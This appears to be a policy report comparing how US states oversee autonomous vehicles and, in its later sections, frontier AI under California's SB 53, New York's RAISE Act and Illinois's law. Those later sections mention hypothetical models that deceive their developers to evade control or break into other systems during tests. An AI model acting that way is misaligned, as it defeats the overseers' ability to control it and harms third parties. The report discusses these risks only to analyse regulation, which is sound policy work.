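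Arizona state senator Bolick proposed *autonomous vehicles; safety; data* (Arizona Legislature, 2026). As introduced, the bill would require the transport department to approve where and in what conditions each company's driverless cars may drive. Companies would have to report mileage, collisions and near misses every quarter, and tell the department about major software updates within ten days. Their cars would have to pass tests that the department certifies, such as spotting a motorcycle in poor light. Each violation would carry a penalty of up to $25,000 a day.

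The bill is the closest Arizona has come to what the NTSB asked for, and in some ways it goes further. Independent assessors would do some of the work of the expert group the NTSB recommended. But the bill would not require companies to explain how they will keep their test operators attentive, and operator inattention was the main failure in Tempe.

### DriveOhio's two jobs

Ohio's governor, John Kasich, created DriveOhio by executive order in January 2018, two months before the Tempe crash, and it became an office of the state's transport department. In May he signed a second order allowing AV tests. A company must register with DriveOhio and describe itself, where it wants to test and the conditions it will test in, according to *US States Are Enacting Legislation About Self-Driving Vehicles* (Low 2018), which reprints a summary by the National Conference of State Legislatures. Each vehicle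 must have a designated operator, who can be outside it. Companies also send DriveOhio their safety plans and crash reports.

This gives DriveOhio a defined role that Arizona's committee never had. A company cannot lawfully test in Ohio without registering with it, and its staff see what happens on the road. But registration involves little judgment, and the governor holds the power to pause testing.

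DriveOhio also tries to attract AV companies to the state. This is a clear dual mandate, because the same office reads the reports when those companies' cars hit people.

There is a reasonable case for combining promotion and regulation in one office. Companies will probably tell a friendly office more than an inspector, and staff who work with engineers every week learn things that a licensing clerk would not. A small state office may also be unable to afford separate teams. And if registration requires only that a company supply the right information, officials make few judgments that a promotional mission could distort.

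The difficulty comes when an official has to use judgment. If a company reports three minor crashes in a month, the official can file the reports, ask the company for an explanation, or recommend that the governor pause the tests. The order does not require the official to act. The office will look successful if the company stays and expands, but nobody will get credit for preventing a crash. Congress faced a larger version of this problem with the Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, and split the agency up in 1974.

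Giving the governor the pause power is a partial safeguard, because the official who recruited the company does not have to be the one who stops it. But governors like to attract companies too, and Ohio's governor would depend on DriveOhio to learn that something was wrong.

The Arizona case suggests that this kind of bias does its damage before a serious accident. The promotional mission mattered when the state chose not to ask Uber any questions. Ducey had welcomed Uber personally, but he still had its testing suspended after Herzberg's death made the national news, because doing nothing had become more politically damaging than losing a company. In Ohio, too, a governor would probably act after a fatal crash. A run of stalled cars or minor collisions, like the ones San Francisco recorded, would be less likely to come to the governor's attention.

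Many of the first AV specialists in state government, including those in Ohio and Arizona, had instructions to help the industry. Wisconsin's governor told a steering committee in 2017 to advise on "how best to advance the testing and operation" of AVs, and Idaho's governor asked a committee in 2018 to find laws that impeded testing, according to Low.

### Pennsylvania's voluntary permit

Pennsylvania's transport department, PennDOT, set up an AV policy task force in June 2016. It did not publish testing guidance until July 2018, and Uber was testing in Pittsburgh in the meantime. Members told the NTSB that the Tempe crash had significantly influenced the guidance.

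PennDOT's guidance included much of what the NTSB later recommended to Arizona. A company had to train its operators, explain how it would deal with fatigue and inattention, and test in simulation and on closed courses first. It also had to submit either a risk plan or the safety self-assessment that NHTSA invites companies to publish. To test above 25 miles per hour, a company needed a second person in the front of the car or extra training for a single operator. PennDOT gave no permits for cars without a person inside, because the state's vehicle code required a driver.

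The permit was voluntary, so PennDOT could not keep a company off the road just by refusing one. Even so, all six companies testing in the state had applied by the time of the NTSB's report. PennDOT said companies valued the permit as a stamp of approval. It returned all six companies' first applications for more documents or clarification.

This is good evidence that PennDOT was reading the applications, whereas Texas must approve any complete application and Arizona did not require one. It is weaker evidence that PennDOT's review made testing safer. Uber resumed testing in Pennsylvania in December 2018 with two operators in each car and a top speed of 25 miles per hour, which was much more careful than its testing in Tempe. But PennDOT would have allowed one operator at that speed, so Uber went beyond the requirement, probably because of the crash. The NTSB cautioned that nobody had comprehensively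 studied whether any state's testing rules reduced harm.

The voluntary approach also depended on companies wanting PennDOT's approval. Six well-known firms that are testing with safety drivers and hoping for better laws are likely to want it, but a company with no reputation to protect is less likely to.

### The 2022 law

Pennsylvania replaced the voluntary scheme with Act 130 of 2022, which lets highly automated vehicles operate without a person inside. A company must first get a certificate from PennDOT, so a refusal is now legally binding.

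PennDOT authorizes testing within ten business days, while California's utilities commission has taken months over Waymo's requests. The department asks for safety cases covering work zones, school zones and snow. Companies have had trouble with the first two, as Waymo's freeway ban in California and its school bus recall show. Snow is a sensible addition for Pennsylvania because much AV development has happened in warm places. Abruzzo listed the climate first among the reasons to test in Arizona.

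Ten business days is enough time for PennDOT to notice that a safety case is missing a section, but probably not to find a flaw in the argument, unless it has engineers ready to start the day the file arrives or pauses the deadline while it asks questions. The first six applicants all had to answer questions, so if PennDOT approved every new application within ten days, it would either be receiving much better applications or be checking them less.

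PennDOT can also suspend a company after a serious crash, including a crash in another state that involved the same software. This power is sensible because one software fault can affect a company's whole fleet. After the Cruise crash in San Francisco, other states had to rely on the company to stop its driverless cars in their states. PennDOT could act without waiting for the company to stop voluntarily, but it would still need to learn of the crash and find out which software the car was running.

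An advisory committee helps PennDOT with AV policy, but the department issues the certificates and imposes the suspensions. A committee member who thought a company's snow testing was inadequate would have to persuade PennDOT to act.

### Power or advice

| State | Specialists | What they do | Who can stop a company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arizona | Oversight committee, then an informal team | Advise and share information | Transport department, through a notice procedure |
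| Ohio | DriveOhio | Register testers; receive safety plans and crash reports | Governor |
| Pennsylvania | Task force, then an advisory committee | Wrote the 2018 guidance; now advise | PennDOT |

None of these specialists could stop a company on their own authority. DriveOhio comes closest because companies must register with it, but registration gives it information more than control.

Advice still had very different effects in Pennsylvania and Arizona. PennDOT used a document from Pennsylvania's task force to question every applicant, so the members' views reached companies even while the permit was voluntary. Arizona's committee advised a department that did not take applications. If its members had concluded in October 2016 that a single test operator was unsafe, there would have been no application on which to require a second.

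Maine took a middle approach. Its governor's 2018 order created a committee to evaluate proposed pilot projects and make recommendations, and required companies to apply for a permit before operating. The expert group that the NTSB recommended to Arizona would have worked similarly. It could not have suspended anyone, but the state could not have granted a permit until the experts had read the applicant's plan.

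## Expertise, speed and enforcement compared across the states

Expert review before a permit is issued is useful only if the agency has people who can do it. California has published more than the other states about who does this work, and few people do it there.

### Who reads the applications

In May 2024 a single analyst led the autonomous vehicle (AV) programme at California's utilities commission (CPUC), according to a budget agenda from the California Senate Budget and Fiscal Review Committee (2024). The state had funded the post to cover both AVs and ride-hailing, but the commission had moved the analyst to AVs full time. The work included rulemaking, applications to four permit programmes and dealings with the public. The governor's budget proposed $210,000 a year for another analyst, who would take over AVs so that the first could go back to ride-hailing, which would still have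 left the AV programme with one lead analyst.

Terra Curtis, who runs the CPUC division in charge of AVs, told a state Senate hearing in March 2026 that the commission had received "one or two analysts" for this work over the past six years, according to a transcript published by CalMatters. She said the volume of complaints was not overwhelming her staff. Waymo's fourth request had been waiting for 55 days by then, and staff took another five weeks to ask their two questions about it. Curtis was referring to complaints rather than applications, but the same people probably handle both in a team that small.

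Miguel Acosta of the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) said the same about his own staff's workload, without giving a number. The best evidence of what the DMV spends on expertise is its cost estimate for a bill to restrict driverless deliveries, which would have required the department to evaluate the technology. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 33 (Aguiar-Curry)* (2025) gives the DMV's estimate as about $1.23 million a year for five years: $500,000 for outside technical experts, $250,000 for a project management contractor and $475,000 for the DMV's own staff. The DMV already had consulting contracts for AV deployment and based the contract prices on them.

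It had done so from the beginning. For its first rules, the DMV hired the Berkeley researchers at PATH to advise on testing, performance and safety requirements. It also set up a steering committee with the Highway Patrol, the insurance department, three other state transport bodies and the federal safety agency, NHTSA. Hiring academics suits rulemaking, because a department writes a rule once and then applies it for years. Reviewing safety cases is harder to contract out, because each company's argument is different and someone at the department still has to decide whether the consultant's doubts justify refusing a permit.

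The Highway Patrol's crash investigators do some of the specialist work, reviewing the plans that tell emergency crews how to deal with each company's cars. But in June 2026, six weeks after new DMV rules opened the way for trucks with nobody aboard, a Highway Patrol official told legislators that its inspection stations were not ready for them (CalMatters, *Assembly Standing Committee on Transportation*, 2026). The gap may not matter for a while, because a company must first drive 500,000 miles with a test driver.

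California may find it hard to hire more people. The DMV and the Highway Patrol both rely mainly on the state's Motor Vehicle Account, which could be insolvent as soon as 2028–29, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 1246 (Cortese)* (2026). The administration has said it will limit new work until then. The bill would have the Highway Patrol approve a manual override system for each driverless vehicle and certify the technicians who attend stalled cars. The patrol estimated it would need 61 new staff and about $17 million a year for this, according to the same analysis. This work would not include any review of how the software drives.

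The evidence for Texas and Pennsylvania is indirect. Texas's $195,000 estimate was for technology, which is consistent with a department that checks whether a form is complete. Pennsylvania's transport department (PennDOT) returned its first six applications with questions, so someone there could tell a weak answer from a good one. An agency may also be unable to use the information it collects. Buckley and colleagues interviewed officials in seven states and found that they wanted detailed operating data but had difficulty getting useful information out of it.

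### The federal specialist behind the states

A state with one analyst might reasonably expect the federal government to supply the expertise it lacks. NHTSA has technical skill. It traced Pony.ai's crash to rounding errors in the code, and it got the full Cruise video before California's regulators understood what had happened.

But NHTSA did this work after something had gone wrong, and it still has no test that driving software must pass before launch. AV companies told Buckley and colleagues that they expect NHTSA to write the national safety rules, while California's DMV says its approach follows the federal model of self-certification. Until California began requiring safety cases in April 2026, federal and state regulators could each point to the other as responsible for checking whether the software drove well.

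The California Senate Transportation Committee's *Autonomous Vehicles in California* (2026) warns that the SELF Drive Act, a bill then before Congress, would preempt all state and local AV regulation, including the rules of both California agencies. Renée Gibson of the Autonomous Vehicle Industry Association told the June hearing that her members want federal law to control only design, construction and performance standards. She thought California's new rules mostly stayed clear of those. Broad preemption would remove the state checks before any federal test of driving software existed to replace them.

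### The cases side by side

| Host | What it checks before operation | Days to a decision | Powers held | Powers used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California DMV | Test miles, safety case, operating limits, insurance | Unclear | Refuse, suspend or revoke; restrict since April 2026 | 17 suspensions and revocations by June 2026; barred Waymo from freeways that November |
| CPUC | Passenger safety plan, DMV permit, insurance | 42 to 241 | Fine, modify, suspend or revoke | Suspended Cruise and fined it $112,500 |
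| Texas DMV | Signed statements | 37 at most for the first companies | Restrict, suspend or revoke, usually after notice | None known |
| Arizona transport department | Signed statement and police plan, for driverless cars only | None, because filing is enough | Restrict or suspend registration, usually after notice | None known under the 2021 law |
| DriveOhio | Registration details | Unclear | None of its own; the governor can pause tests | None known |
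| PennDOT | Safety cases, including for work zones and snow | 10 business days | Refuse or suspend | Returned all six first applications, under the earlier voluntary scheme |

The figure of 17 for California comes from the DMV, which told both 2026 hearings that it had issued three revocations and 14 suspensions since 2014. The California State Assembly briefing for the June hearing counted only two actions. The DMV's number is presumably more accurate, since the department knows what it has issued, but it named only Cruise and Pony.ai as examples. The DMV may be counting each permit separately, in which case Cruise's suspension counts twice, but that would still leave about a dozen cases without a public explanation. Those cases could involve missed insurance filings or dangerous driving. Either way, they weaken the argument that the DMV's old powers were too drastic to use.

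The department has also used its power over state licenses to make and sell cars, which are separate from AV permits. In 2022 it filed a complaint that Tesla was misleading customers by advertising its driver-assistance software as "Full Self-Driving". A judge ruled for the DMV in late 2025, and Tesla had 60 days to correct the problem or lose those licenses. Tesla added "(Supervised)" to the name, which the DMV accepted, and then sued to overturn the ruling.

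The case took more than three years, but an AV commission might not have been able to bring it. Tesla's software needs a human watching the road, so in California it is not legally an AV. The DMV could act because it already licensed Tesla as a manufacturer. This is the best example in the state cases of a generalist agency benefiting from its other duties.

### Why the table cannot rank the agencies

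Companies interviewed by Buckley and colleagues looked for strong demand, good roads and predictable rules when choosing where to operate, and said that heavy reporting requirements made a place less attractive. An executive of Aurora, which develops driverless trucks, told the June hearing that California's lack of clear rules had forced the company to invest elsewhere. A state with light rules may therefore attract more companies, or companies that would have struggled in California. Its record would then reflect both its regulator and the kind of firm that chose to operate there.

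Fleet size is an even bigger problem. Since 2021, companies have reported 1,352 AV crashes to NHTSA from California, 435 from Arizona and 237 from Texas. The federal reporting thresholds are the same in each state, so state reporting rules do not explain the gap. Differences in miles driven probably explain much of it, but the public mileage figures do not match the crash counts.

Comparing crash rates across the states can be misleading. By September 2025 Waymo had driven about 127 million miles nationally, 64 million of them in California, according to the California Senate Transportation Committee. Dividing California's 1,352 crashes by 64 million miles gives 21 crashes per million miles. Dividing the 672 crashes in Arizona and Texas by Waymo's other 63 million miles gives 11. By this measure, the state with the strictest rules looks about twice as dangerous as the two with the lightest.

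The calculation wrongly divides every company's crashes, including those of Cruise and dozens of firms testing in California, by Waymo's miles alone. The crash counts also run into 2026, after the mileage data end. A Waymo lawyer told the June hearing that the company had driven more than 90 million driverless miles in California, and using that figure cuts the state's rate to 15. Some of the 63 million miles were in states other than Arizona and Texas. San Francisco's streets are also more crowded than the suburbs of Phoenix, so even correct rates might differ for reasons regulators don't control.

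A fair comparison requires the same company's mileage and crash counts in each state over the same months. California has collected mileage since April 2026, but Texas and Arizona do not collect it.

Deaths are a worse guide because there are so few. The Senate committee's paper cites outside sources who put Waymo's fatality rate at nearly double the human average, based on two deaths in 127 million miles. That is 1.6 deaths per 100 million miles, against a national average of about 1.2 in recent years, so "nearly double" looks too high. With only two deaths, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2 to 5.7, so the cars could be much safer than human drivers or much more dangerous. The committee says the numbers are too small to settle the matter. Bernard Soriano of the DMV told the June hearing that it was still too early to say definitively, though he thought the trend was good.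 In about 40% of the 983 collisions that companies reported to his department during testing, a human driver hit the AV from behind.

Crash counts also leave out much of what cities complain about. Waymo's cars illegally passed school buses in Austin, but none of those incidents was a crash. San Francisco's fire department answered 284 emergency calls in 2025 for passengers asleep in driverless cars whom the company could not wake. In 277 of them, firefighters woke the passenger, who then left. Those calls kept crews out of service for 113 hours, and none was recorded in the federal database.

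### Agency type, or powers and data

California and Texas both gave the main job to a motor vehicle department. California's department reads safety cases and can take a fleet off the road immediately, while Texas's must approve any complete application and usually has to give notice before it acts. Because both states chose the same kind of agency, the difference comes from their statutes and rules.

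Comparing one agency before and after a change in its rules gives better evidence than comparing different agencies. Seven months after the California DMV gained the power to restrict permits, it barred Waymo from freeways and left the rest of the service running. In Arizona, by contrast, a 2021 law slowed down the same department that had stopped Uber within days in 2018.

Legal powers do not explain everything, though. The DMV could have required reports on stalled cars years before it did, and it had a better source of information than the social media posts mentioned in the Assembly's briefing. Acosta told the March hearing that San Francisco's fire department had for a time sent its incident reports to the DMV, whose staff reviewed them and raised them with the companies. If so, the DMV had the information and the authority to demand more, but for a long time it chose to rely on meetings.

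Staff numbers explain less about approval times than one might expect. The CPUC approved Waymo's second request in 42 days in early 2024, when one analyst led the programme. Waymo's fourth request, which was more complicated, took 198 days in 2026, when the commission had at least as many staff. More analysts might have helped, but so might a binding deadline.

Access to company data looks like the strongest of these explanations, and the details of a reporting rule matter a great deal. The CPUC's broader definition had covered all 1,593 of Waymo's stops in the San Francisco blackout, while the DMV's new reports on stalled cars would have covered at most about one in 25, because in the other cases the cars drove on by themselves. When the Assembly committee's chair, Lori Wilson, asked whether the blackout would have been reportable, Gibson said it depended on how the regulator interpreted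 the rule and promised a better answer later.

The commission was also ahead on crash reporting. In November 2024 the CPUC (2024) began requiring every AV operator, whether in a pilot or in full service, to report collisions to it within a day. The DMV did not extend its own crash reporting to deployed cars until 17 months later. The commission had the better reporting rules, but it does not regulate driving, so it could not restrict a car for driving badly as the DMV could.

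The kind of agency still affects which risks its staff think to ask about, as the CPUC's question about children riding alone suggests.

Much of the table also has a common cause. A legislature that wants to attract AV companies will tend to choose a friendly host agency and give it weak powers, so the effects of the two choices are hard to separate. California is susceptible to this too. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed bills in 2023 and 2024 that would have required a human safety operator in heavy AVs. He argued in 2023 that existing law already provided "sufficient authority to create the appropriate regulatory framework."

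### How far the comparison carries over to frontier AI

Most of what state regulators learned about AVs started with people who encountered the cars on the street. Firefighters saw cars block their engines, and a school district had records of cars passing its buses. When a frontier model helps a criminal find a flaw in a company's software, bystanders see nothing to report, and the victim may never learn that a model was involved. A complaint system like the one in Texas would miss most such cases.

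The timing also differs. An AV company can run its software on a private track without endangering the public, so a permit to use public roads comes early enough. A frontier model may become dangerous while it is still inside the company, if someone steals it or if it breaks into other systems during a test. A permit required only for public release would come too late to prevent either. A mistake may also be impossible to undo. California could order Cruise's cars off the road, but nobody can recall a model once the developer has let the public download it.

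An operational design domain (ODD) is also hard to define for a general-purpose model. A regulator can confine a robotaxi to dry streets below 35 miles per hour because those limits describe where it might hurt someone. The same general-purpose model can draft a letter or write malicious code, and users can often disguise a harmful request as a harmless one. Test miles have no obvious equivalent either, because a million harmless conversations are weak evidence of what the model would do for a determined attacker.

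Waymo's school bus fault and its trouble in the San Francisco blackout each affected many cars at once, so AV regulators have already faced widespread failures on a small scale. This weakens the contrast between single vehicles and widespread AI failures. An AI regulator would also need to know about updates after release and be able to act on them.

California has licensed up to 58 AV testing companies at once, while only a handful of firms build frontier models. A small staff might be enough for an AI regulator to know each of those firms well. But the regulator would have few companies to compare, and most people qualified to work for it would have worked for one of them or might want to. The DMV could turn to PATH, which had studied automated vehicles for decades and did not sell them. An AI regulator would need similarly independent advisers, who may be harder to find.

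The lesson of the Cruise crash for AI is that a regulator should have the right to the original records, not only a company's presentation of them, and that employees should have a protected way to contact it. This matters more for AI because another agency is unlikely to have its own copy of the evidence, as NHTSA did in the Cruise case.

How a law defines a reportable incident matters at least as much. If developers must report only incidents that cause serious injury, the regulator will learn nothing from cases in which a model nearly caused one, just as the DMV's definition would have excluded most of the blackout. Scott Moura, a professor who testified in June, argued for collecting early warnings such as hard braking instead of waiting for enough people to get hurt. He also wanted the data made public so that outside researchers could check it, which would give a small agency some of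 the expertise it cannot afford. Publishing reports is harder with frontier AI, because a detailed account of how someone got past a model's safeguards could help others do the same. The regulator would have to keep some reports confidential and would need its own staff to read them.

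## State frontier AI laws: who was given the job in California, New York and Illinois

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law that requires frontier AI developers to report serious incidents. California chose its emergency office to receive the reports, and New York chose its financial regulator. Illinois also requires a yearly audit by an outside party, which the other two do not. Only California's law is in force, so most of the evidence about how these choices work comes from there.

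### The board that California nearly had

In 2024 the California Legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations at a cost of more than $100 million. Before training such a model, a developer would have needed safety protocols, protection against hackers and a way to shut the model down completely. The bill would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk and required them to hire an outside auditor.

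The bill would also have created a Board of Frontier Models, a specialist unit inside the state's Government Operations Agency. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the board would have issued guidance, set standards for the auditors and updated the definition of a covered model by regulation. The Attorney General would still have brought the court cases.

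Governor Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it did not consider whether a model was being used in a high-risk setting. The passages the committee quotes contain no objection to the board.

Newsom then asked a group of experts to propose a policy. They reported in June 2025, and Wiener wrote much of their advice into SB 53, which Newsom signed exactly a year after the veto.

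| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (enacted) |
|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | Those training models above 10^26 operations and $100 million | Those training models above 10^26 operations, with most duties only for companies with revenue above $500 million |
| Before release | Assess the model; no release if the risk is unreasonable | Publish a safety framework and a report on the model |
| Outside audits | Required | None |
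| Who updates the definitions | Board of Frontier Models | Legislature, with advice from the Department of Technology |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of the model's computing cost, then 30% for repeat offenses | $1 million per violation |

Newsom's objections explain few of these changes. SB 53 still covers only the largest models, and its revenue test ties it more closely to company size. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups complained about this, citing the Chinese company DeepSeek as a small developer with a powerful model, an example Newsom's own experts had already used.

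The better explanation is that SB 53 had to get past industry opposition. In July 2025 the bill still required yearly audits from 2030, a delay meant to let the young AI auditing industry grow, according to the committee's earlier analysis of *SB 53*. By September legislators had removed the audits, despite the experts' emphasis on independent evaluation. They had also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. Anthropic supported the amended bill, which the Assembly passed 45 to 7.

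Developers are learning to train models more efficiently, so a dangerous model may eventually need fewer operations than the threshold of 10^26. The board could have changed the threshold itself. Without the board, the Department of Technology can recommend a change once a year, but the Legislature has to pass a bill to make it.

### What developers file in California

SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, addresses "catastrophic risk". The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines this as a foreseeable risk that a frontier model will help to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control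 of its developer or user.

A large developer, meaning one above the $500 million threshold, must:

1. publish a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk, and follow it;
2. publish a report with each new model that summarizes its risk assessments and any role outside evaluators played;
3. send the Office of Emergency Services (OES) a summary of its assessments of the risks from using its models inside the company, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses;
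4. report critical safety incidents to OES within 15 days of discovering them.

Only the Attorney General can sue for penalties, and could seek up to $1 million for each violation, which is at most 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue. A company violates the law if it fails to follow its own framework, so a voluntary promise becomes a legal duty. But the company writes the framework and can weaken it at any time, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

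Smaller frontier developers must report incidents too, but the penalty section covers only large ones. A company with $400 million in revenue could hide an incident without owing a penalty under that section.

California does not require frontier developers to get permission to train or release a model, so the state has no permit to revoke. Even Texas, by contrast, requires robotaxi companies to hold an authorization that it can suspend.

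The biggest gap is in the definition of a critical safety incident. Theft of a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, counts only if it leads to death or injury, and the same is true of loss of control. A third category covers harm from a catastrophic risk that has already come true. The only near miss that counts is a model deceiving its developer outside a test to get around its controls, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk.

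In 2025, legislators narrowed SB 53's definition of a reportable incident to incidents that actually cause harm. A developer that discovered a foreign spy had copied its best model would therefore have no duty under the law to tell OES until somebody got hurt. It would also have no duty to report that a model had broken into another company's computers and caused only modest damage, unless the model had also deceived the developer. The DMV's early reporting rules for robotaxis had much the same gap.

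### What an emergency office can do with a technical report

Earlier versions of SB 53 sent incident reports to the Attorney General, whose Department of Justice expected to need eight staff, according to the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025). Amendments on 5 September 2025, a week before the Assembly voted, sent the reports to OES instead, so nobody had estimated what the work would cost the office.

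The governor's 2026–27 budget proposed two posts and $618,000 a year for OES to run the reporting system, according to the California Senate Committee on Budget and Fiscal Review's *Subcommittee No. 5 Agenda* (2026). The Department of Justice still asked for eight posts and $2.2 million, though it would no longer receive the incident reports. For comparison, the same budget proposed three posts and $668,000 for OES to help cities and counties plan for pets in evacuations. The California Assembly Budget Committee's *2026-27 Assembly Democratic Budget Plan* approved the AI request in full.

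The Office of Emergency Services (OES) is a reasonable place to send some of these reports. It oversees the state's threat assessment system and the California Cybersecurity Integration Center, which hosts the reporting portal. If a developer reported that criminals had used its model to attack a power grid, OES would know which utilities to call. It may share reports with the governor, the Legislature, the federal government and other state agencies, and passing on warnings is a large part of an emergency office's work.

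OES would have more trouble with a report that a model had deceived its developer. Someone would have to judge whether the explanation was plausible and whether other companies' models might do the same, but the report must give only the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened and whether it involved use inside the company. That is less detail than the DMV requires about a robotaxi that stalls in traffic.

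SB 53 does not let OES demand a company's records, send an inspector, impose a fine or order a model offline. OES staff who doubted a report could pass it to the Attorney General. SB 1047 would have let the Attorney General ask for unredacted copies of a developer's documents. SB 53 makes companies keep the unredacted versions for five years but gives the Attorney General no express right to see them, so the office would have to rely on its general investigative powers.

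The deadlines do not suit an emergency office either. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, which could be the police. OES might not learn of the incident for another two weeks.

The office's record on technical projects is also a reason for caution. It has spent $456.6 million since 2019 on a new 911 network that it first expected to finish in 2022 and now expects to finish in 2030. Senate staff found that its earlier updates had left out or understated serious problems. Running a telephone network differs from reading AI incident reports, but both require staff who can challenge a technology company's claims.

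Almost a year after the law took effect, outsiders cannot tell how well any of this is working. Cal OES invites developers and the public to submit reports on its *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page, but the page does not give the number received. The first annual summary of incidents that OES has reviewed is due from 1 January 2027. It will be anonymous, and because so few companies are covered, OES may have to leave out most of the useful detail to avoid identifying them. No penalties are known to have been imposed under SB 53.

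The Department of Technology also has until 1 January 2027 to deliver its first recommendations on the definitions. According to the California Senate Budget and Fiscal Review Committee, the department requested one new manager, partly to liaise with the other agencies, and warned that it would miss the deadline without the post. In total, California planned eleven new posts for frontier AI oversight across three agencies.

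### New York's financial regulator

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. That version would have required developers to report incidents within 72 hours to the Attorney General and the state's homeland security and emergency division, so New York at first made roughly the same choice as California. Penalties would have been up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

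Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December on condition that the legislature amend it. In a memorandum she complained that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

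Most of the amendments copied California's law. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*, the two laws require identical frameworks and transparency reports and define catastrophic risk the same way. The amendments also cut the maximum penalties to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. New York kept its 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, so California's OES could learn of an incident twelve days after New York did.

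The amendments also created an oversight office inside the Department of Financial Services (DFS), which regulates banks and insurers. The office is a specialist unit in a generalist agency, and Alston & Bird notes that its authority extends to large AI developers outside finance. Developers will report incidents to the office, and members of the public can too.

New York probably chose DFS, a bank regulator, because it already does similar work. DFS began licensing cryptocurrency firms in 2015, before most states had rules for them, and since 2017 it has required financial companies to report serious cybersecurity incidents within 72 hours. It is used to dealing with large companies that have good lawyers. It also charges the firms it supervises for the cost of supervision, and the new office can charge fees to AI developers, which protects it from the kind of shortfall that threatens California's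 Motor Vehicle Account.

None of this teaches anyone how to tell whether a model could help make a pathogen. DFS staff will probably be good at noticing that a company's board never saw a risk assessment, or that two of its documents contradict each other. California's utilities commission could leave the technical oversight of self-driving cars to the DMV, but New York has no second agency to do the technical work on AI, so the office will have to hire technical staff or rely on consultants.

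The office's biggest advantage over OES is that it can make rules. OES may adopt regulations only to accept a federal reporting standard in place of California's. DFS has broad rulemaking authority, so without waiting for the legislature it could require developers to explain in detail how an incident happened. The California DMV's record with robotaxis suggests that rulemaking power alone guarantees little.

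DFS also shares enforcement with the Attorney General, according to Davis Polk, which described the DFS office as "as-yet-unnamed". The law is not yet in force, so the office has no mandatory reports to review or violations to penalize. It is unclear how many people DFS has hired for the office, or whether its rules will be ready by January.

### Illinois and the private auditor

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on 6 July 2026. Most of its duties come from the California and New York laws, including publishing frameworks, reporting incidents and protecting whistleblowers. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), the important addition is that large developers must hire an independent third party to audit their compliance every year.

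In Illinois, disclosures to the state and the whistleblower rules begin on 1 January 2027, and the framework and audit duties begin a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). So no developer has had to undergo an audit under the law yet. Like California, Illinois stops its cities and counties from writing their own rules. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* notes that repeat violations have their own maximum penalty.

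Audits are a reasonable way to make up for a shortage of expertise in government. A state that cannot hire engineers away from AI companies can make those companies pay for outside engineers, and an auditor inside the company can see records that OES has no power to request. An audit in the first half of 2028 could reveal that a developer was ignoring its own framework. In California, that would probably come to light only if an employee spoke up.

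The weakness in Illinois is that the company hires the auditor. Financial auditing has the same problem, and after Enron collapsed, Congress created a board in 2002 to inspect the firms that audit public companies. California's vetoed bill would have had its own board set standards for AI auditors. Unless someone in Illinois sets such standards, a developer could shop around for a lenient auditor.

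Even with better auditors, a compliance audit that uses the developer's own framework as its standard can show only whether the company did what it promised, so a company that promised little will pass.

The timing may also be tight. California's legislators thought in 2025 that the auditing industry needed until 2030 to get ready, and Illinois has given it until 2028. There are few large developers, though, so a few competent auditing firms might be enough.

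### Whether states know enough

The staffing figures are the best evidence for critics who think frontier AI is too technical for states to oversee. The Department of Justice planned to fill its eight posts with attorneys, analysts, IT specialists and legal secretaries, and to use some outside consultants. OES asked for two people, and the Department of Technology asked for one manager. None of these posts clearly calls for someone who can test a frontier model. Anthropic supported SB 53 but told legislators that it would rather have the federal government handle frontier safety than a patchwork of states.

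The drafters can reasonably reply that they wrote the laws so that states would not need to test models. SB 53 makes companies publish what they do and leaves researchers, journalists and competitors to judge it. It sets no technical standard, and an official needs no technical expertise to see that a required report is missing. Congress had also not acted, and Anthropic conceded in its letter that AI progress "won't wait for consensus in Washington."

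This reply works for the documents that companies publish, but not for confidential ones such as incident reports and summaries of the risks from models that companies use internally. Outside researchers will never see those documents, which may contain the most serious warnings, so state staff have to understand them. The Attorney General would also need technical help to prove that a company had broken its own framework, since the company would have most of the evidence.

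Illinois lawmakers estimate that the three states account for about 40% of the US AI market, and they describe the states' laws together as a state-led national standard (Dougherty, 2026). Developers are unlikely to write a separate framework for each state, so the strictest rule may end up applying everywhere. This is a good argument about the laws' reach, but it doesn't help the two people at OES. The three states could share staff or reports at little cost, and SB 53 already lets OES send reports to the federal government.

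### The federal effort to override them

Federal preemption could end all three arrangements. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year freeze on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December President Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and other agencies to look for ways to override them.

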